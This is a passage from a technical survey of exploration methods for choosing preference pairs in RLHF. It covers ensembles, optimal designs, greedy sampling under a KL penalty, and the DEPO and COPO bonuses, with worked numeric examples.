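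Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, tested the bonus term in problems where the learner observes rewards directly. It generally helped in linear and logistic problems but tended to hurt with neural networks, where the samples were less accurate and a large bonus made the errors worse. This is a reason to start with draws that omit the bonus when working with language models.

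### Ensembles in place of a posterior

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) points out that nobody can compute or sample the exact posterior for a reward model built on a large transformer. Even with a posterior, a reward function drawn from it would not write responses by itself. Researchers usually train an ensemble in place of the posterior, as in RUNE, often with small output networks on one shared language model. They then pick a member at random instead of drawing θ̃.

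An early proposal, *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023), keeps an ensemble of language models and picks one member per prompt to generate both responses. The two responses differ only because generation is random, so comparing them doesn't test one hypothesis against another.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) adapted double Thompson sampling to reward-model training. It used an epistemic neural network, which takes an index as an extra input and predicts a different plausible reward for each index value. Asghari and colleagues, a later team with some of the same members, report that choosing pairs by uncertainty significantly improved the reward model in that study. But the language model stayed fixed throughout, so the candidate responses did not improve.

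The 2026 algorithm updates both models after every batch. Its reward model starts from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and has one main output network plus an ensemble of 100 members. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks, a fixed random one and one trained on the labels. At first, the random networks make the members' outputs differ on all pairs. Training reduces these differences on pairs like those already compared, and the differences that remain indicate what is still uncertain. The added networks increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

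All 100 members train on the same labels, which can make the spread of their predictions shrink too quickly. Suppose that the model is linear, that each member starts from random weights with variance 1/λ, and that a least-squares fit with penalty λ pulls it back towards them. The standard deviation of the members' predictions for z is then √λ times the length of Σ⁻¹z, not the norm. With λ = 1 and ten comparisons on politeness, the members' politeness weights have a standard deviation of 0.09 instead of 0.30, while that of their accuracy weights is still 1. Accuracy is therefore still the direction with the most spread, and so the one to test. Adding different random noise to each member's labels would restore the correct spread.

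To choose a pair, the algorithm generates sixteen responses to a prompt and requests a label for the two whose predicted win probability varies most across the members. This rule is similar to Maximum-Informative-Pair without the step that discards weak responses. It is not a form of Thompson sampling, although the networks are random. Using probabilities also steers the algorithm away from lopsided pairs. When the members roughly agree on a win probability p, its standard deviation across them is p(1 − p) times that of the reward difference. For the same uncertainty about the reward difference, the variance of the win probability is therefore about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than for an even pair. The label is only about 25 times less informative, so the rule avoids lopsided pairs more strongly than an information criterion would.

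### How many labels the ensemble saved

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms on 200,000 prompts: offline, periodic and online RLHF, and online RLHF with the ensemble. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labeller. The more than tenfold saving reported earlier is for the ensemble version relative to offline RLHF.

The fairest test of the ensemble is against plain online RLHF, which also generates sixteen responses but collects a preference between two chosen at random. The ensemble version did better, but the results appear only as curves, without a number for how many labels the choice of pairs alone saved. Some of the gain over offline RLHF came from a small positive constant that both online versions add to every training signal for the policy. Without this constant, performance collapsed after a number of batches.

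Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at one million labels. This is much weaker evidence than the measured tenfold saving, because it comes from fitting a two-parameter curve to each algorithm's results and extending the curves. For offline RLHF, the curve is extended to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts.

### Choosing all the comparisons in advance

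If the prompts and responses already exist, a learner can plan every comparison before any labelling starts. A design gives each candidate pair a share w of the labels. Let V be the sum of w z zᵀ over the pool. After n labels, Σ is about nV if λ is negligible. A D-optimal design maximises log det V. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z in the pool, which is about n times the largest squared norm zᵀΣ⁻¹z after n labels.

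Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that these are the same designs, and that the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z is then d. The average of zᵀV⁻¹z, weighted by the shares, is d for any design, so the largest value can't be below d. zᵀV⁻¹z is the rate at which log det V grows as z gains weight. If some pair had a value above d, moving labels to it would increase the determinant, so the design would not be D-optimal.

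After n labels allocated by an optimal design, no pair in the pool has a squared norm above d/n, where d is the number of features. Getting every norm down to 0.1 takes 1,000 labels with ten features and about 410,000 with 4,096. There is always an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, or 55 for ten features, however large the pool is.

A greedy rule that always adds the pair with the largest norm comes close to the optimal design. That pair also increases log det Σ the most. Suppose one pair differs by 1 in politeness, another by 1 in accuracy, and a third by 0.8 in both. With λ = 1, the squared norms change as follows.

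| Comparisons so far | Politeness pair | Accuracy pair | Mixed pair | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 | mixed |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.56 | politeness (tie) |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.49 | accuracy |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | politeness (tie) |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.35 | accuracy |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 | mixed |

After ten comparisons, the greedy rule has chosen the politeness and accuracy pairs four times each and the mixed pair twice. The optimal shares are 41%, 41% and 18%, and the greedy shares approach them as the number of comparisons grows. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that finding the exact best set of n comparisons is a hard combinatorial problem. But log det has diminishing returns, so for any n the greedy rule gets at least 63% of the largest possible gain.

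Optimal designs are harder to find for very large pools. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) relies on a method that needs only a routine for finding the best option under a given reward. The method calls this routine about d² log d times to produce a design within a factor of order √d of the G-optimal one. For 4,096 features that is roughly 140 million calls, and no such routine exists for the set of all responses a language model could write.

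### Designs for preference data

Liu and colleagues name three main works that apply optimal design to preference data: REGIME for trajectories, a 2024 paper by Scheid and colleagues, and *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024). The last extends the equivalence theorem from pairs to lists of answers that people rank in full. Its algorithm, Dope, computes the optimal share for each question, samples questions in those proportions and fits the reward once at the end.

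Mukherjee and colleagues also explain how uniform sampling can fail. In a simplified version of their example, a pool has 2,000 pairs, of which 1,999 differ only in politeness and one differs only in accuracy. Uniform sampling uses one label in 2,000 on the accuracy pair, while the optimal design uses half. Uniform sampling therefore needs 1,000 times as many labels to measure the accuracy weight equally well.

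The experiments on Dope used simulated labels that followed a linear reward exactly. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, each with five answers, Dope needed 150 rounds to match the ranking error that the best other method reached after 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dataset, each with two answers, it needed 300 rounds to match the best other method after 1,000. The other methods included uniform sampling and APO, a greedy rule that picks the most uncertain pair. In the Nectar test, APO received one comparison per round and Dope a full ranking of five answers, which gave Dope more information per round. This difference doesn't explain Dope's advantage with two answers, where a greedy rule should come close to the optimal design.

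Dope does not use the slope of the logistic function. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects that a design based only on the sum of z zᵀ may not be optimal, and weights comparisons by estimated slopes instead. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive design and found no benefit for pairs. In their theory, though, reward differences never exceed 2, so the slopes vary by a factor of at most 2.4. The weights would matter more if reward differences were larger.

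The dual method also chooses who labels each pair. In a common model, an annotator with reliability b behaves as if every reward difference were multiplied by b. When the true rewards in a pair are equal, an annotator with b = 2 gives four times as much information as one with b = 1. But if they differ by 3, the more reliable annotator gives less than a quarter as much as the other, because the more reliable annotator's choice is nearly certain. A good design therefore has to choose pairs and annotators together.

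### When a design is the better choice

An optimal design suits a company with a fixed pool of responses and paid annotators. It has the same practical advantages as REGIME, and the only cost of a poor response in the pool is paying for its label. The statistics are also simpler because earlier labels never influence which pairs annotators see. Once there is enough data, the tighter error bound for single pairs therefore applies without the separate stages that Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel needs.

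Optimal design has the drawback of treating every direction as equally important, whatever the reward. For the four responses A, B, C and D, the D-optimal design gives each of the six possible pairs a sixth of the labels. Half of the labels therefore involve B, even if earlier data show that B is bad. If only one pair in the pool differs in some direction, the D-optimal design gives that pair exactly 1/d of the labels. With ten features (d = 10), a single garbled response could therefore also take up a tenth of the labels.

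A learner can limit this waste by repeatedly running a design on the remaining candidates, discarding those that have clearly lost, and computing a new design. This is less convenient because the learner has to wait for each batch of labels. A design for the current pool also doesn't help with responses that only a better policy would produce. Liu and colleagues add that the linear approximation behind these designs is still poorly understood for deep reward models.

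### Nine ways to choose a pair under one protocol

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine rules for choosing pairs of responses in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, using the same set of about 60,000 prompts for each rule. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each wrote one response to every prompt. Most rules then picked two of the 30 responses. A large language model scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average won. To evaluate each resulting dataset, the researchers used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

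Four of the rules use no estimate of uncertainty. Random picks two responses at random. UltraFeedback has the judge score four responses and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and treats the larger model's response as the preferred one.

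The other five use an ensemble of 20 small networks on a frozen reward model. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for the win probability. Double Thompson sampling works as described above. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the opponent against which that chance is lowest. The two new methods, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB, look for pairs with a large difference in quality. DRTS pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another, and DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic win probability.

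| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO (points, average of four benchmarks) | Gain of reward model (points) | Average judge score, winner / loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 | 4.5 / 3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 | 4.7 / 3.8 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 | 4.9 / 1.6 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 / 2.9 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 | 3.7 / 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 | 4.9 / 4.6 |
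| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 | 4.9 / 4.7 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 | 4.8 / 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 | 4.7 / 2.1 |

All three rules from the bandit literature did worse than random pairs when the data was used for DPO. For reward models, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB again did worse than random, while InfoMax was within 2 points of it, a difference the researchers treat as noise. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 pairs from the random, UltraFeedback or bandit rules. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs.

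The judge's scores suggest why. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as intended, but paired them with other excellent responses, which keeps regret low but gives DPO little contrast to learn from. InfoMax tended to choose small, older models, whose quality was the hardest to predict.

The advantage of the new rules is less certain for reward models than for fine-tuning. In five repeats with different random seeds, the average gains after DPO were 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still far above random. The reward-model gains averaged 27.7 and 28.2, no better than random pairs in the main test. (The researchers tuned the ensemble separately for each purpose, which may explain part of the drop.)

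The experiment is also a weak test of uncertainty about reward differences. InfoMax adds up the uncertainties of two single responses. This has the same drawback as in RUNE, although a penalty that keeps the networks' predictions centred near zero reduces it. The Thompson rules draw each response's reward separately instead of drawing one reward function for all of them. The experiment included no rule that paired the highest with the lowest predicted reward while ignoring uncertainty, so the gains of DRTS and DeltaUCB may come entirely from the contrast between the paired responses, as the success of DeltaQwen, which needs no labels, suggests.

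The results also depend on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did very well on large datasets, while DeltaQwen's performance dropped.

These results don't contradict those of Asghari and colleagues. Their algorithm collects a label on the most uncertain pair to improve the reward model. When it updates the policy, it also uses the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, which provide contrast without another label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, whenever DPO trains the model, one labelled pair has to both improve the reward model and provide contrast for the policy update.

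### The methods side by side

| Method | What it maximises | What it computes | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-Informative-Pair | norm of the pair, among responses that could still be best | fitted weights, Σ⁻¹, norms of all pairs | low regret |
| Joint rule | both estimated rewards plus c times the norm | the same | low regret |
| Main and exploratory policies | estimated reward minus the KL penalty for one policy, distance from it in the norm for the other | average features and a second policy | a good final policy |
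| VPO, XPO and SELM | fit to the labels plus a reward for optimism | a policy loss with an extra term, no Σ | a good policy, from responses generated during training |
| Double Thompson sampling | reward under a separate random draw for each response | two draws from the posterior or an ensemble | low regret |
| Feel-good Thompson sampling | the same, with optimistic draws more likely | approximate posterior samples | low regret with a guarantee of order d√T |
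| Ensemble variance (Asghari and colleagues) | variance of the predicted win probability | predictions of 100 small networks | an accurate reward model for the current policy |
| D- or G-optimal design | log det Σ, or equivalently the reduction of the largest norm | shares of labels for a fixed pool | accurate reward differences across the pool |
| DRTS and DeltaUCB | difference in quality, under random draws or optimistic bounds | mean and spread of each response's predicted reward | a dataset for fine-tuning |

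## When sampling without a bonus is enough

The methods so far all add something to make the learner try uncertain responses. But the KL penalty already keeps the policy random, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, in one sense, this randomness explores enough by itself.

In each round, Wu and colleagues' learner draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and a person picks the better one. The learner then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward under the KL penalty. This is called greedy sampling because the learner uses the fitted reward without adding a bonus, although the policy remains random. Xiong and colleagues allow the same pairing if old comparisons cover the best policy well, but Wu and colleagues don't need old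 comparisons.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret grows only like log T, compared with √T in the earlier analyses of bonuses. Optimistic algorithms can also achieve log T regret, and one called KL-UCB did so first. Neither result contradicts Saha and Gopalan's lower bound of order √(dT), which applies to reward without a KL penalty.

For a linear reward, the bound for greedy sampling grows like log²T, because the complexity of the reward class contributes another logarithm. The advantage over √T therefore appears only after many comparisons. At 10,000 comparisons, √T is 100 and log²T is 85, while at a million they are 1,000 and 191.

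### Why small errors cost so little

Without a penalty, a learner that picks the worse of two responses loses the whole difference in their rewards. Under a KL penalty, a small error in the fitted reward shifts the policy's probabilities slightly, and the objective is flat near its maximum, so the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

For example, suppose two responses have equal rewards and equal probabilities under the reference policy, and β = 0.1. If the fitted model overrates one of them by 0.05, the policy produces it 62% of the time instead of 50% and loses 0.0030. If the error is half as large, the loss is 0.0008, about a quarter as much.

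Wu and colleagues bound the shortfall in each round by 1/β times an average squared error in the estimated reward differences. Each error is at most c times the norm of the pair, so the regret bound contains a sum of squared norms, which the elliptical potential lemma limits to order d log T. The earlier proofs needed the sum of the unsquared norms, which led to √T. The faster rate is due to the penalty, and a learner can benefit from it with or without a bonus.

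The lemma covers only pairs that people compare, but the shortfall also depends on errors for responses that a better policy would produce. Optimism solves this problem because we can average the squared error over the learner's own policy when every estimate is at least as high as the true reward. A greedy learner, by contrast, might underrate a good response and then seldom produce it.

The KL penalty limits how rarely the reference policy can produce a response that the best policy favors. The best policy for any reward is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β)/Z(x). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both exp(r/β) and Z(x) lie between 1 and exp(1/β), so every candidate policy gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. For example, if the best policy produces some response half the time and β = 1, the reference policy must produce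 it at least 18% of the time. Because the reference policy supplies one response in every comparison, the responses that the best policy favors keep appearing in the data.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites a related 2024 result that online RLHF needs only local coverage, while offline DPO needs global coverage. Wu and colleagues show that greedy fitting also works on fixed data without pessimism, provided that the data cover the reference policy's responses. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the greedy policy fails no matter how many labels are collected, but there is no KL penalty and almost no data on the good responses.

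### The exponential factor

Sampling without a bonus introduces a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β. This factor is exp(1/β) in Wu and colleagues' theorem, but (1/β) exp(2/β) in the proof in their appendix. With optimism, the corresponding factor is only 1/β.

| β | exp(1/β) | (1/β) exp(2/β) | 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 4.9 × 10⁹ | 10 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ | 50 |

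OpenAI reported β = 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that value, the bound for greedy sampling exceeds the largest possible loss for any number of comparisons people could ever make. If rewards range over R instead of 1, the exponent becomes R/β, so a range of 5 with β = 0.1 gives the same exponent as a range of 1 with β = 0.02. A larger range also makes κ smaller, which increases the bound further.

The optimistic factor of 1/β comes from *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies a learner that chooses among K responses to one prompt and observes rewards directly. The learner gives a bonus of √(2 log(TK/δ)/N) to a response it has tried N times. Its regret is at most of order (K/β) log²T, and the paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee less than order (K/β) log T.

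This holds only while 1/β is below about √(T/K). With a weaker penalty, the best possible rate is √(KT), the same as with no penalty. For 16 responses and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is β = 0.04. In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, worst-case regret grew like √T without a penalty. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, more so when the penalty was stronger.

Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factor is necessary for greedy sampling. Li and Yan's exponential lower bounds don't settle the question because they concern optimistic fits.

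For a linear reward and a fixed list of responses, a small change to the proof often removes most of the factor exp(2/β). A probability can't exceed 1, so no policy can multiply a response's probability by more than 1/p, where p is its probability under the reference policy. Let p₀ be the smallest reference probability on the list. The average squared norm that matters for the shortfall is then at most 1/p₀ times the average for two responses from the reference policy. By the triangle inequality, that second average is at most four times the average for the pairs people compare, because both reference responses can be measured against the same response from the current policy. So 4/p₀ can replace exp(2/β). For six equally likely responses, 4/p₀ is 24 for every β.

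A weak penalty is therefore much less of a problem when the reference policy produces all the good responses fairly often. For whole responses from a language model, p₀ is tiny. But if the reward depends only on the kind of response, the probability of each kind matters instead.

When the penalty is strong, greedy sampling may have a better guarantee than optimism. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves a bound for greedy sampling that grows like a power of log T and has no explicit dependence on the eluder dimension, while bounds for optimism usually depend on it. This makes sense because a policy that stays close to the reference policy produces data much like a fixed random sample, and it is easier to predict well on more data of the same kind than on whatever an optimistic learner chooses next. As the penalty weakens, the policy becomes more concentrated, and extra exploration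 gives the sharper bound.

A learner can also do without the penalty if its policy changes gradually. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) studies a learner that starts from a uniform policy over a list of actions. In each round, it multiplies each action's probability by exp(−η × predicted loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This learner achieves near-optimal regret without a bonus. But it observes losses instead of preferences, and a language model's reference policy is far from uniform.

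### A simulation with six responses

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with a bonus in a small linear problem. Each prompt is a random vector x of five numbers, and each of the six responses is a fixed vector a of five numbers. The reward is xᵀWa, where W is an unknown 5 × 5 matrix. In this report's notation, φ(x, a) consists of the 25 products of an entry of x with an entry of a.

The optimistic version adds a bonus to the reward, equal to 0.3 or 0.5 times the norm of the difference between φ(x, a) and the reference policy's average feature vector. It uses this higher reward to choose the policy for one response and, like greedy sampling, draws the other from the reference policy. With β = 1, average regret over five runs grew similarly for all versions and was slightly higher for greedy sampling. Additional greedy runs with β = 1/2 and β = 1/3 also converged.

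Greedy sampling worked in this simulation even though the rewards average about 3 and the theorem assumes that they never exceed 1. But exploration is easy here, because a reference policy that gives each of six responses a reasonable share will sample all of them within a few dozen rounds, so there is little left to discover with a bonus. The bonus also subtracts a single average for all prompts, which doesn't fully cancel the features that responses to the same prompt share. The simulation supports greedy sampling when the penalty is strong and the list of responses is short, but it doesn't test a weak penalty or rare responses.

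### Regret that stops growing

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that when both responses come from the current policy, the total loss of greedy sampling can stay below a fixed limit forever. The result uses a different measure of loss, which counts only the reward lost by giving the response that the fitted model ranks highest. Once that response is the best one for every prompt, the total loss stops growing, even if the policy's probabilities are still somewhat wrong.

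The proof requires the best response to lead every other by at least a fixed gap for almost every prompt, under every reward function the learner might fit, not just the true one. A reward function that picks the wrong response then loses at least a fixed amount on average and predicts people's choices worse by at least a fixed amount. The chance that it still fits the labels best after t comparisons falls exponentially with t, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

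The gap condition rules out the usual linear model, in which the learner may choose any weights in a ball or a box. Suppose two of these weight vectors give different best responses to some prompt. Moving gradually from one vector to the other changes the rewards gradually, so at some point two responses tie for best and the gap is zero. The condition can therefore hold only if all the allowed weights give the same best response to practically every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. A finite set of candidate weight vectors can satisfy the condition, but with language models the gap would probably still be tiny, which is also the difficulty with APPO's guarantee.

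Kang acknowledges that the reward functions in the paper's simulation violate the condition, since they include one that gives every response a reward of zero. The simulation uses the same kind of linear problem as before, with a uniform reference policy and 20,000 possible prompts. Kang searched random problems for one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 for every prompt, and found one on the 47th attempt. With β between 1/3 and 1, the loss was close to zero well before the hundredth comparison. This shows that greedy sampling can quickly find the best of six responses, even where the theorem doesn't apply.

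The fixed limit also depends strongly on β. For pairwise comparisons, it contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute difference between a reward and the reference policy's average reward. With B = 0.5, the factor is 55 for β = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ for β = 0.1. So the difficulty with weak penalties remains even when regret is bounded.

### Prompts that do the exploring

Varied prompts can also make a learner explore. A mathematics question may produce two responses that differ in accuracy, while a request for advice may produce two that differ in politeness. A learner that just picks the responses with the highest estimated reward on both kinds of prompt will gather information about the weights on both accuracy and politeness.

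Wu, Yang and Shen (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Diverse Contexts*, proved a strong result of this kind for learners that observe rewards directly. Each option has its own weight vector, so trying one option gives no information about the others. They assume that every option is the best one for some prompts, and that the feature vectors for those prompts span all directions. They also assume a minimum gap between the best option and the rest.

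When each option is the best one for some prompts, choosing well produces enough data about every option, and the total expected regret stays below a constant however long the learner runs. If some option is never the best, the learner has to keep testing it, and regret of order log T is unavoidable. The theorem shows that varied prompts shorten exploration, but it doesn't show that a greedy learner would succeed, because the algorithm it covers still uses a bonus.

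With preference data, the feature differences between responses have to vary, because features that depend only on the prompt cancel out. Suppose the average of (u·z)² over greedy comparisons, where z is the feature difference, is at least m for every unit vector u. After T comparisons, the norm of any difference of length 1 is at most about 1/√(λ + mT). If feature differences have length at most 1, m can't exceed 1/d, where d is the number of features. With ten features, λ = 1 and the best possible m of 0.1, every norm falls to 0.1 after 990 comparisons, which is about as good as an optimal design. If the least-tested direction has only a hundredth of that variation, getting every norm down to 0.1 takes 99,000 comparisons.

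*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong et al., 2026) uses a condition like this to remove the exponential factor. Its algorithm takes one response from the greedy policy and the other from an exploration policy whose responses, over all prompts, cover every feature direction. If C is the smallest average squared feature in any direction, regret is of order d⁴ log²T/(βC) or d²√(T/C), whichever is smaller. The powers of d are high because the model allows circular preferences (a over b, b over c and c over a) and so has about d² unknown parameters instead of d. The result also holds for many penalties other than the KL divergence.

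Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling from several language models or at several temperatures could provide this variety. The prompts still have to cover the feature space, or the learner will miss some features. A chat service with millions of users may come close to covering common features such as accuracy and length, but a model that answers questions about one product probably won't. Even varied prompts don't help with a feature that the policy never varies. If every response is equally polite, for example, the comparisons can't show how much raters value politeness.

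### When a bonus should matter

A bonus is most useful when the penalty is weak and the reference policy rarely produces good responses. Suppose one kind of response appears once in 10,000 draws from the reference policy, has a reward 1 higher than that of ordinary responses, and differs from them only in a feature that no comparison has tested.

| β | Best policy's probability for the rare kind | Value gained over the reference policy |
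|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00007 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 0.82 |

With β = 1, the rare kind is hardly worth finding, because even the best policy almost never produces it. With β = 0.1, it is worth finding, but a greedy learner still produces it only at the reference rate. With two draws per comparison, the rare kind first appears after about 5,000 comparisons on average. By then, the learner has lost about 580 units of value.

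A bonus of 1 for the untested feature would raise the rare kind's estimated reward to its true value, and the optimistic policy would immediately produce it 69% of the time. With β = 1, the same bonus would make almost no difference, raising the probability only to 0.03%. In practice, the bonus's advantage at low β is smaller, because the model must first generate one such response.

The case for a bonus is stronger when the prompts are all alike, because the learner then has to wait for the rare kind of response to appear before it can learn the feature's weight. If the same feature varied often among responses to some other kind of prompt, greedy comparisons on those prompts would reveal its weight, and the fitted model would favour the rare kind of response without ever having seen it.

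The number of labels matters because greedy sampling often delays a discovery rather than preventing it. With a million comparisons, waiting 5,000 comparisons is a small loss, but with only 1,000, the rare kind will probably never appear. Having few labels also limits what a bonus can do. If 4,096 features are untested and only one matters, 1,000 labels are too few to test each feature separately, and most comparisons the bonus favours will be between ordinary responses and unfamiliar ones that are no better.

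## Computing the bonus for language models, and what experiments found

To compute the norm for a language model, a developer has to freeze a copy of the network, combine its hidden states into one vector for each response, and choose a practical scale for the bonus instead of using the theoretical confidence radius.

Zhang and colleagues' DEPO algorithm adds the norm to the DPO loss. Bai and colleagues' COPO adds an estimated visit count instead. Li and colleagues, who measured κ on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, use the norm to choose pairs and update the reward model after each label with little computation.

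### One vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues average the frozen reference model's last hidden states over the response. They then multiply this average by a fixed random matrix, most of whose entries are zero, to project it to 512 numbers.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, introduced this recipe to help models find more varied solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They started with a large pool of responses to one problem, repeatedly picked the response whose vector had the largest norm relative to those already picked, and checked the picks with a program. Averaging over all tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using only the last or second-to-last token. They also used the squared norm as a bonus in reinforcement learning. On one set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model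 trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts per problem as a model trained without it solved in 256.

These results suggest that averaged hidden states capture real differences between responses. Tuyls and colleagues could use the norm of a single vector because a program scored each answer by itself, while Zhang and colleagues use the norm of the difference. (They also subtract the average vector of the responses to each prompt, which has no effect on the difference.)

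A random projection to 512 dimensions changes the squared length of a typical vector by about 6%, but it can distort the norm used for the bonus much more. Once comparisons have covered all 512 projected directions, no new pair looks completely untested, even if its responses differ in a direction that no comparison has covered in the original 4,096 dimensions.

The projection makes Σ⁻¹ 64 times smaller, and updating it with the Sherman-Morrison formula takes about 262,000 operations per comparison instead of 17 million. Both numbers are tiny compared with the computation needed to generate a response, so speed is a weak reason to project. A better reason is that large norms run out after fewer comparisons. Testing perpendicular directions one at a time gives 1,536 norms above 0.5 with 512 features, compared with 12,288 with 4,096. With too many features, nearly every pair looks new and the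 bonus doesn't distinguish between them.

### The bonus in DEPO

DEPO replaces the confidence radius with a multiplier that depends on past norms. The bonus for a pair is

q = 0.02 × (norm of the pair) / (median norm of past pairs).

A typical pair has q = 0.02, and a pair with three times the median norm has q = 0.06. In the theory, c times the norm shrinks as labels accumulate, so the learner gradually stops exploring. But DEPO's typical bonus stays at 0.02 no matter how much data is collected, so it measures only how unfamiliar a pair is compared with other pairs.

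In the theoretical version, the learner maximises the DPO log-likelihood plus α times the average of σ(estimated reward difference + q). The average is over pairs of responses, with a drawn from the policy and a′ from a sampling policy. The policy can therefore increase this term by producing responses that differ from the sampling policy's in directions that the data covers poorly.

Zhang and colleagues take much the same shortcut as Chen and colleagues did for SE-POPO and leave out the part that needs fresh responses at every training step. The practical algorithm maximises

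DPO log-likelihood + α × the sum, over past comparisons, of σ(u + q),

where u = β log(π(a′|x) / π_ref(a′|x)). By default, both responses come from the current policy, and a′ is simply the second of the two.

### What the bonus does to a training step

In the practical loss, q is a number computed from stored vectors, and changing the policy does not change it. The gradient of each extra term is

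σ′(u + q) × β × ∇ log π(a′|x).

Without the bonus, the first factor would be σ′(u). The bonus therefore changes only the size of the push on the policy, not its direction. The slope σ′ is greatest at zero and symmetric around it, so the bonus strengthens the push when u + q is closer to zero than u is, that is, when u < −q/2. In that case, the policy has made a′ less likely than under the reference policy. For any response that the policy has made more likely, the bonus weakens the push.

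In the published formula, the push raises the probability of a′. This is odd because a′ is the opponent in the theoretical version, where its log-probability has a minus sign. Leaving out the other response should give σ(q − u), which lowers the probability of a′, as in XPO and SE-POPO. With that sign, the bonus strengthens the push when u > q/2.

The difference may be a misprint, but the published sign fits Zhang and colleagues' concern that a policy may abandon poorly tested responses too early. It supports the probability of responses that the policy produced, slightly more so if that probability has fallen and the pair was unfamiliar.

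The effect is small with either sign. Shifting the argument by q changes the slope by a factor of at most exp(q), a change of 2% for a typical pair and 6% for a pair with three times the median norm, and usually by less. For example, with β = 0.03, the value in the main experiments, a response whose probability has fallen by a factor of 22,000 has u = −0.3, and a typical bonus strengthens its push by 0.3%.

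The sum also includes only pairs already in the data. If none of these pairs differ along some direction, no term in the loss favours that direction. DEPO also doesn't use the norm to choose which pairs to label.

### What DEPO's guarantee adds

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on preference regret, the total loss in win probability. They assume that the true reward is linear and belongs to a finite list of M candidates. If S is the upper limit on the length of θ*, regret is of order

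√T log M + exp(O(S)) d√T,

up to logarithms. Under an extra diversity condition, the second term becomes exp(O(S)) √d (√(T/m) + 1/m²). As in the earlier argument about varied prompts, m is a lower limit on the average squared feature difference in any direction, here in every round.

The second form replaces d with √(d/m), but diversity can improve the bound only by logarithmic factors. This is because the proof limits feature differences to length 1, so m is again at most 1/d and √(d/m) is at least d.

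For 512 features, the term √d/m² is at least 5.9 million. Preference regret can't exceed 1 per round, so the diverse bound is uninformative for runs of fewer than 5.9 million rounds. The first term also grows with d in practice, because a list that approximates all linear rewards with d weights needs log M roughly proportional to d. The theorem covers the version with fresh responses, in which the policy can influence the bonus, but not the loss that Zhang and colleagues used.

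### From the norm to visit counts in COPO

Bai and colleagues start from the confidence ellipsoid's optimistic bonus, which is c times the norm of a policy's average feature vector. They then switch to one-hot features and the count formula 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times a response has appeared. This treats each response separately, although comparisons give information only about differences between responses.

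The switch also replaces the norm of the average vector with the average of the individual vectors' norms, which is the better measure for exploration. If λ = 1 and a policy spreads its probability equally over 16 responses that have never appeared, the norm of the average vector is 0.25, but the average count bonus is 1.

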